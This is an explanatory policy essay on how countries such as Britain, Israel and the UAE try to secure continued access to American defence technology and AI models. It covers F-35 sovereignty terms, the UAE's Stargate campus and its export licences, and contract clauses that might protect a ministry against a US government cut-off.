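A contract gives a buyer rights against its supplier, but the supplier's government is not a party to the contract and can forbid the supplier to fulfil it. Air forces that fly American jets have faced this problem for decades. Britain and Israel bargained for special terms on the F-35 fighter and got some of what they wanted. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has since made a much larger deal over AI, in which an Emirati company builds a huge data-centre campus and American companies run the computers. None of the three countries obtained a binding promise that the US government would keep supplying them whatever happened.

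### What Britain and Israel got on the F-35

The American company Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 stealth fighter for the United States and its allies. The jet runs on millions of lines of code, and each air force also needs mission data, which are files that help the jet recognise enemy radars and missiles. A jet with old mission data still flies, but it may not warn its pilot about a new missile.

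Britain put about $2 billion into developing the F-35 and was the only top-level partner. In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, told a US Senate committee that Britain would not buy the jet without the technology to operate and upgrade it independently. The threat carried some risk because Britain was planning two aircraft carriers to fly the jet from. In May George W. Bush and Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain the F-35 so that it kept "operational sovereignty" over the aircraft. In December Drayson signed the agreement for the next stage.

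The promise did not cover the source code. In November 2009 an American programme official told Reuters that no partner would receive it, and that the United States would write and distribute the upgrades. British staff prepare their own mission data with Australians, but at a laboratory on an American air base in Florida.

Israel agreed to buy the F-35 in 2010 and wanted to install its own electronics. After long negotiations, Washington let it add an Israeli command and communications system and Israeli electronic-warfare equipment, which detects and jams enemy radar. Israel also got a test aircraft for trying out its additions. The Israeli systems work alongside the core software without replacing it, much as a ministry can add its own instructions and tools to a closed AI model without changing its weights.

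Neither country got the core source code or an unconditional right to parts and updates. Turkey's experience shows the risk of depending on the United States for them. Turkey was also a partner, made more than 900 of the jet's parts and planned to buy 100 aircraft, but in July 2019 the United States expelled it from the programme for taking delivery of a Russian air-defence system. The jets already built for Turkey never left the United States, and years later Turkey was still trying to recover the roughly $1.4 billion it had paid.

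In March 2025, when some Europeans feared that Washington could disable their F-35s remotely, the Pentagon's programme office denied that the jet had a "kill switch". Washington hardly needs one, since a fleet without parts and updates becomes less useful month by month. But an air force that already has the jets could keep using them in the meantime. A customer of a hosted AI model has no copy to fall back on if access is cut off, so it depends much more on a promise of continued service.

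### An Emirati campus with American operators

The UAE's AI campus depends on foreign suppliers for both chips and models. If they cut it off, the chips already in the UAE would keep working for years, but the American models could stop within hours.

The United States and the UAE announced the AI campus in May 2025, during Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile site with 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, the largest outside the United States. The first part is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that costs $30 billion.

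| Part of Stargate UAE | Who provides it | How Washington could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | G42, an Emirati AI company | Little direct power |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle | Orders to both companies |
| Chips | NVIDIA | Refusing or withdrawing export permission |
| Network equipment | Cisco | The same |
| OpenAI's models | OpenAI | An order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 |

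Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. G42 pays for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a page on the Emirati president's official website, mohamedbinzayed.ae, describes the supplier roles.

It is less clear how much of the campus will serve the UAE itself. The Commerce Department said the computing was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the biggest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. The department expects them to serve customers across a region that holds nearly half the world's population. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* reports that the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year,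 with 20 percent going directly to G42. That would leave up to 400,000 for other buyers, mainly American companies. This split doesn't determine who uses the chips, because Microsoft can sell computing to an Emirati bank and G42 can sell it abroad.

The Emirati government would not need much of the campus for its own office work. On the earlier estimate for Kimi K3, 100,000 officials would need 24 cabinets of chips, each drawing up to 140 kilowatts:

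24 × 140 kilowatts = 3,360 kilowatts, or about 3.4 megawatts.

That is under 2 percent of the campus's first 200 megawatts, before cooling. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the completed first gigawatt could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. But the public announcements do not reserve a fixed share for the government or give it the right to take over the machines in an emergency.

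### Permissions with an end date

American officials attached conditions from the start. According to The National (2025), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Washington would authorise advanced data centres abroad only if they used operators and cloud providers it had approved. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for access to chips.

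Even so, the first export approvals went to American companies and G42 missed out, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). G42 then had to make further concessions, and TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* describes many of them.

| Date | What G42 or the UAE accepted | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Removing Huawei equipment; audit rights and a board seat for Microsoft | $1.5 billion from Microsoft |
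| May 2025 | Cutting AI ties with China; investing in American data centres | The campus agreement |
| November 2025 | Security and reporting requirements | Permission for G42 to buy up to 35,000 NVIDIA chips |
| By February 2026 | A monitoring system that shows American officials who is using G42's clusters | A restated commitment to chip access in March |
| July 2026 | No new condition published, but the US cited the UAE's help in the war on Iran | Chips without individual licences until April 2027 |
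| Under discussion | Selling a majority of G42 to American companies | Possibly, access after April 2027 |

The last row rests on a Bloomberg report of exploratory talks, on which G42 declined to comment.

The monitoring system lets the supplier's government inspect the buyer, whereas an audit clause normally lets the buyer inspect the supplier. Washington has a reasonable case for this, since it fears that Chinese companies could use the chips remotely, and a technical check is better evidence than a promise. But the UAE gets no comparable view of how OpenAI trains or changes its models.

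The July rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), allows three groups to receive advanced chips without individual licences: Emirati government agencies, eight American companies including OpenAI and Oracle, and G42 together with its affiliate Core42. There is no publicly stated limit on the quantity (Il Foglio, *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE*, 2026).

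For G42 and Core42, this permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" or win a new approval. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define that phrase. The government agencies' permission has no expiry date, but it does not cover state-owned companies or contractors. A ministry could therefore still buy chips in May 2027, but it might need a licence to let G42 use them.

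The rule also leaves in place part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts dangerous users and uses and includes the military-intelligence provision that Lutnick cited in his June letter to Anthropic. The Commerce Department could presumably send a similar letter about shipments to Abu Dhabi before April 2027. Export law exempts such rules from the usual procedure, so the department issued the July rule without asking for public comment and could withdraw it just as quickly.

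The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Microsoft already owns part of G42, but G42 still has no permanent right. TNW argues that each concession has secured only a temporary permission. This is a little harsh, since G42 has gone from having no permission to having an unlimited one. Still, G42 has to plan buildings that will last for decades around an exemption that lasts 270 days.

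The UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China also removes part of its fallback, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. It is not publicly known whether the promise bars a ministry from downloading Kimi K3 and storing it for emergencies, but the UAE has reason not to try because it needs American approval every year.

### Missiles and data centres

War has been a more immediate threat to the campus than export law. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In September Amazon's website still showed disruption to its cloud services in the region, according to The Straits Times. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, which included a map purporting to show the site. Two people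 familiar with the project confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

Emirati planners are reconsidering the single campus. Four of Reuters' sources said the project will probably become a network of data centres spread across the country. Officials are also considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said in September that the work was progressing as planned. In December, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete, though this doesn't show how many chips are running in them.

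The strikes complicate the case for local hosting. If the UAE required all government AI to run inside the country, an attack on a few sites could stop the service. A ministry could keep working if its contract allowed it to switch to a data centre in Europe, but its data would then fall under another country's law, and the switch would not protect it from an American cut-off. A buyer worried about both attacks and a cut-off needs permission to run its AI abroad in wartime and a model it can run at home without the supplier.

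### What the agreements promise about continuity

After a March 2026 meeting, the State Department restated its commitment to "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", as Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported. This is the closest public statement to a continuity term, but it covers chips, not models, and depends on compliance that American officials would judge. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raises the idea of publishing the security requirements attached to the November approvals. Publishing them would at least let outsiders tell whether a later refusal was justified.

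OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the project as the first in OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government". That coordination may make Washington less likely to disrupt the project by accident, but it does not oblige Washington to consult Abu Dhabi before acting.

Britain got even less from the Technology Prosperity Deal, which it signed with the United States during Trump's state visit in September 2025. The deal is a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. It includes plans for joint research and cooperation between the two countries' AI testing centres, but does not guarantee British customers continued access to American models. That December, Washington paused work on the deal over unrelated trade disputes, including one over Britain's tax on digital services.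 Leicht thinks much of the deal pointed in the right direction and regrets that it stalled.

The pause shows a weakness of such broad agreements. A government can use the AI part to get concessions on food standards, and the other side has no court to go to. An ordinary contract between the health service and a developer would cover less but be enforceable.

Countries can also get access without any agreement between governments. Winter-Levy and colleagues write that Anthropic extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the June order cut them all off. The first trusted partners to regain access were American organisations.

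Ukraine relied on Starlink, the satellite network run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, without firm terms for the service. In 2022, its sea drones lost their connection as they headed for Russian warships in Crimea. Musk had decided not to activate the service there, and Ukraine had no standing to compel him (Gupta, 2026, *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*). A contract that named the area of service might have given Ukraine a claim against SpaceX, but it would not have restored the connection in time for the attack.

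### Eight clauses a buyer could ask for

A contract clause that helps a buyer in a dispute with the supplier can offer very little protection when the supplier's government intervenes. This table compares the two situations for a foreign ministry that rents an American model.

| Clause | Ordinary dispute | Washington forbids the service |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before withdrawal | Time to test a replacement | Useless against an order that takes effect at once |
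| Fixed model version | Protects work tuned to one model | Useless if the supplier hosts it |
| Audit and logs | Evidence of what the model did | The ministry keeps any logs it already has |
| Limits on the supplier's changes | Prevents unannounced new filters | Weak if the government demands the change |
| Second supplier | Lowers prices and covers outages | Strong only if the order does not cover it too |
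| Transition help | Speeds up the move | Strong if the help came before the order |
| Refund | Returns money for lost service | Probably payable, but doesn't restore the service |
| Stored weights | Full fallback with enough chips | Strong if the ministry can already run them |

The clauses that survive an order mostly concern things the ministry already holds when the order arrives. Promised help with migration within 90 days of termination could require a licence. It would be better for the contract to require the supplier to deliver its prompts, settings, test results and instructions for switching models every quarter, so that nobody has to ask for them in a crisis. Logs should go to the ministry's own servers each day. If the contract provides for stored weights, whether the ministry can use them depends on the key arrangements described earlier.

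Although a notice clause can't make the Commerce Department delay an order, it can still require the supplier to tell the ministry within two hours and to name the models and users the order covers. With that information, a hospital would have known on 12 June 2026 whether to switch to an older Claude model or leave Anthropic altogether.

A contract term that holds the model version fixed is more useful than it seems in ordinary times. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with a stricter filter, customers had no choice about the change. A ministry could ask for 60 days of access to both the old and new versions, so that it can repeat its tests before the old one is withdrawn. The clause needs an exception for urgent safety fixes, backed by evidence that the buyer's own experts can examine, because no supplier could sensibly promise to keep serving a version with a dangerous flaw.

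Refunds are small compared with the harm. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days. A ministry that had paid $500,000 for the year would get back

$500,000 × 19 ÷ 365 ≈ $26,000.

That would not cover the cost of a day of serious disruption at a tax office. The parties could instead agree on a fixed payment for any long outage, whatever its cause, and have a bank in the buyer's country guarantee it. The supplier would charge for the risk. If it put the chance of an outage at 5 percent a year and the payment was $2 million, it would add at least $100,000 to the annual price (0.05 × $2 million). The ministry might do better to spend that money on a fallback.

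The value of a second supplier depends on where it comes from. Suppose that each of two American developers has a 5 percent chance of a long outage in a given year, for unrelated reasons, and that there is a separate 2 percent chance of an order covering all American models. These figures are invented, but they show how the risks combine. A ministry with one supplier has a

1 − (0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 6.9 percent

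chance of losing its service. With both suppliers, the chance of losing them together is at most

1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.05²) ≈ 2.2 percent,

and nearly all of that comes from the order that covers everyone. A third American supplier would barely help. A European model or a stored open-weight one would, even if it were worse.

### How two sentences can cancel a promise

Most large commercial contracts include a force majeure clause, which excuses a party that cannot perform because of events outside its control. Many also let the supplier suspend a service to comply with the law. Suppose a Norwegian ministry had signed a contract with the following terms for Fable 5 at its launch.

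| Clause | Wording | Effect on 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | The supplier will provide the model for 36 months and give 180 days' notice before withdrawing it. | The ministry expects service until June 2029. |
| Compliance with law | The supplier may suspend the service at once if it believes that continuing could breach any law. | Anthropic can switch off the model that evening. |
| Force majeure | Neither party is liable for failures caused by events beyond its control, including acts of government. | The ministry gets no compensation. |

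These terms protect the ministry against Anthropic changing its mind, but not against the risk that materialised. The ministry loses even the 180 days' notice, because the compliance clause allows suspension "at once".

The word "could" also matters, because a supplier that may stop whenever continuing *could* breach the law can be as cautious as Microsoft was with Amsterdam Trade Bank. A better clause would let the supplier stop only if a binding written order applied to this customer, and only as far as that order required. The supplier would also have to use any wind-down period, apply for a licence, and resume service within a day of the order's end. It would have to keep providing refunds and returning data throughout. A request from the White House, like the one that kept new models from British testers in September, would not excuse the supplier.

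The law that governs a contract can also change who bears the loss. In January 1986 President Reagan froze Libyan government assets held by American banks, including their branches abroad. The next year an English judge nevertheless ordered Bankers Trust, a New York bank, to pay a Libyan state bank more than $290 million. English law governed the London account, and the bank could pay there without doing anything illegal in New York.

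A ministry that hosts a model at home under its own law might make a similar argument, but it would lose that argument if its contract excused the supplier for complying with American law. It should also avoid relying on the default force majeure rules. French law allows the defence only if the parties could not reasonably have foreseen the event when they signed, and since June 2026 an American export order has been easy to foresee. A supplier with good lawyers will therefore write the excuse into the contract.

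None of this would make Anthropic answer a prompt that Washington had forbidden. Bankers Trust could pay Libya in any lawful money, but the Norwegian ministry wants one particular model. A well-drafted contract can't lift an export order, though it is still worth having because it can make suppliers less cautious and decide who pays.

### What would make Washington keep its side

Leicht thinks individual companies' contracts with developers are too weak a basis for importing something as important as AI. The developers are young, still change their prices and products often, and set the terms. He wants governments to negotiate framework agreements that secure the state's access to models and set guarantees for private companies' contracts. The agreements would draw on several developers and on data centres in several places, with software that lets customers switch models easily.

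He also argues that a deliberate cut-off would destroy the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. That should deter a government that thinks it through, but by his own later account Washington did not do so in June. A framework agreement that named a person to call and required a few days' consultation would help more against such carelessness than against a government that had weighed the costs and decided to go ahead.

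Winter-Levy and colleagues put more weight on chokepoints, points in a supply chain where a few firms make something everyone needs. They think finding one is valuable in almost every future they consider, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that AI chips need.

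The F-35 program suggests that supplying parts gives a country little leverage if other suppliers can replace it. Turkey made parts for every jet, but Washington still expelled it from the program after estimating that replacing the Turkish suppliers would cost $500 million to $600 million. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, would be far harder to replace. But a Dutch ban on exporting those machines would take months or years to reduce the number of chips, whereas withdrawing an AI model cuts off its users the same day. The ban would also damage the Netherlands' most valuable company in the meantime. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) points out that American export rules also cover some foreign-made chip equipment that relies on American technology.

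Brookings prefers to organise these positions so that mutual dependence encourages restraint on both sides. It would rather not treat them as weapons, because that invites the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. The two approaches may not differ much in practice, because American officials already know that the chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands, even if no Dutch minister makes a threat.

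Public purchasing is the other source of leverage Brookings proposes. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year, or 13.6 percent of the bloc's GDP. Most of that pays for things like roads and medicines, but 1 percent would be €20 billion, twice the public money in the EU's current tender for large AI data centres. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit a fixed share of their spending in certain categories and open those tenders to each other's companies. It compares this with the early orders that let Airbus raise money and build aircraft.

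The proposal is mainly about robots and industrial AI, where American companies are less dominant, so it would not directly secure a better contract for Claude. The same buyers could still agree on a standard set of clauses and refuse any model sold without them. This would put strong pressure on developers, which want the revenue, but less on Washington, which might respond with licence conditions on chips. Trade rules on public procurement also limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, with exceptions for security.

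There is already some sign of resistance. In August 2026 Reuters reported a draft State Department letter warning the 35 signatories of an American AI statement that the Pax Silica declaration, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, was incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but the draft did not name China, and Brookings notes that the wording could cover a buyers' club of allies. Nobody has established whether the department sent the letter.

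IPPR describes two camps in Britain. One would accept dependence and negotiate the best access it can, and the other would build technology that other countries depend on. IPPR proposes pooling capabilities with other middle powers, which borrows from both approaches, but each member will be tempted to leave the pool. If Washington offered Japan early access to the next model in exchange for dropping the common clauses, Japan would gain at once and the others would lose much of their bargaining power. To discourage this, Brookings would make shared computing and reciprocal purchasing conditional on continued contributions.

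EuroStack (2026), a campaign for European digital infrastructure, rejects the idea that Europe should settle for being a "middle power" in return for access, which it says would make Europe a "tech vassal and colony". The more a country builds its economy around imported models, the more it has to lose if access is cut off, and the more it will concede at the next negotiation. G42 fits this pattern well, having gone from removing Huawei equipment to discussing American ownership.

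The objection applies more to some terms than others. Exclusivity, foreign ownership and a promise to avoid Chinese models all make it harder for a buyer to leave. Portable software, regular delivery of logs and settings, and weights the buyer can run itself make it easier, even in a contract with an American company. EuroStack's alternative of building more at home would also take years, and European hospitals and ministries would still be signing contracts for foreign models in the meantime.
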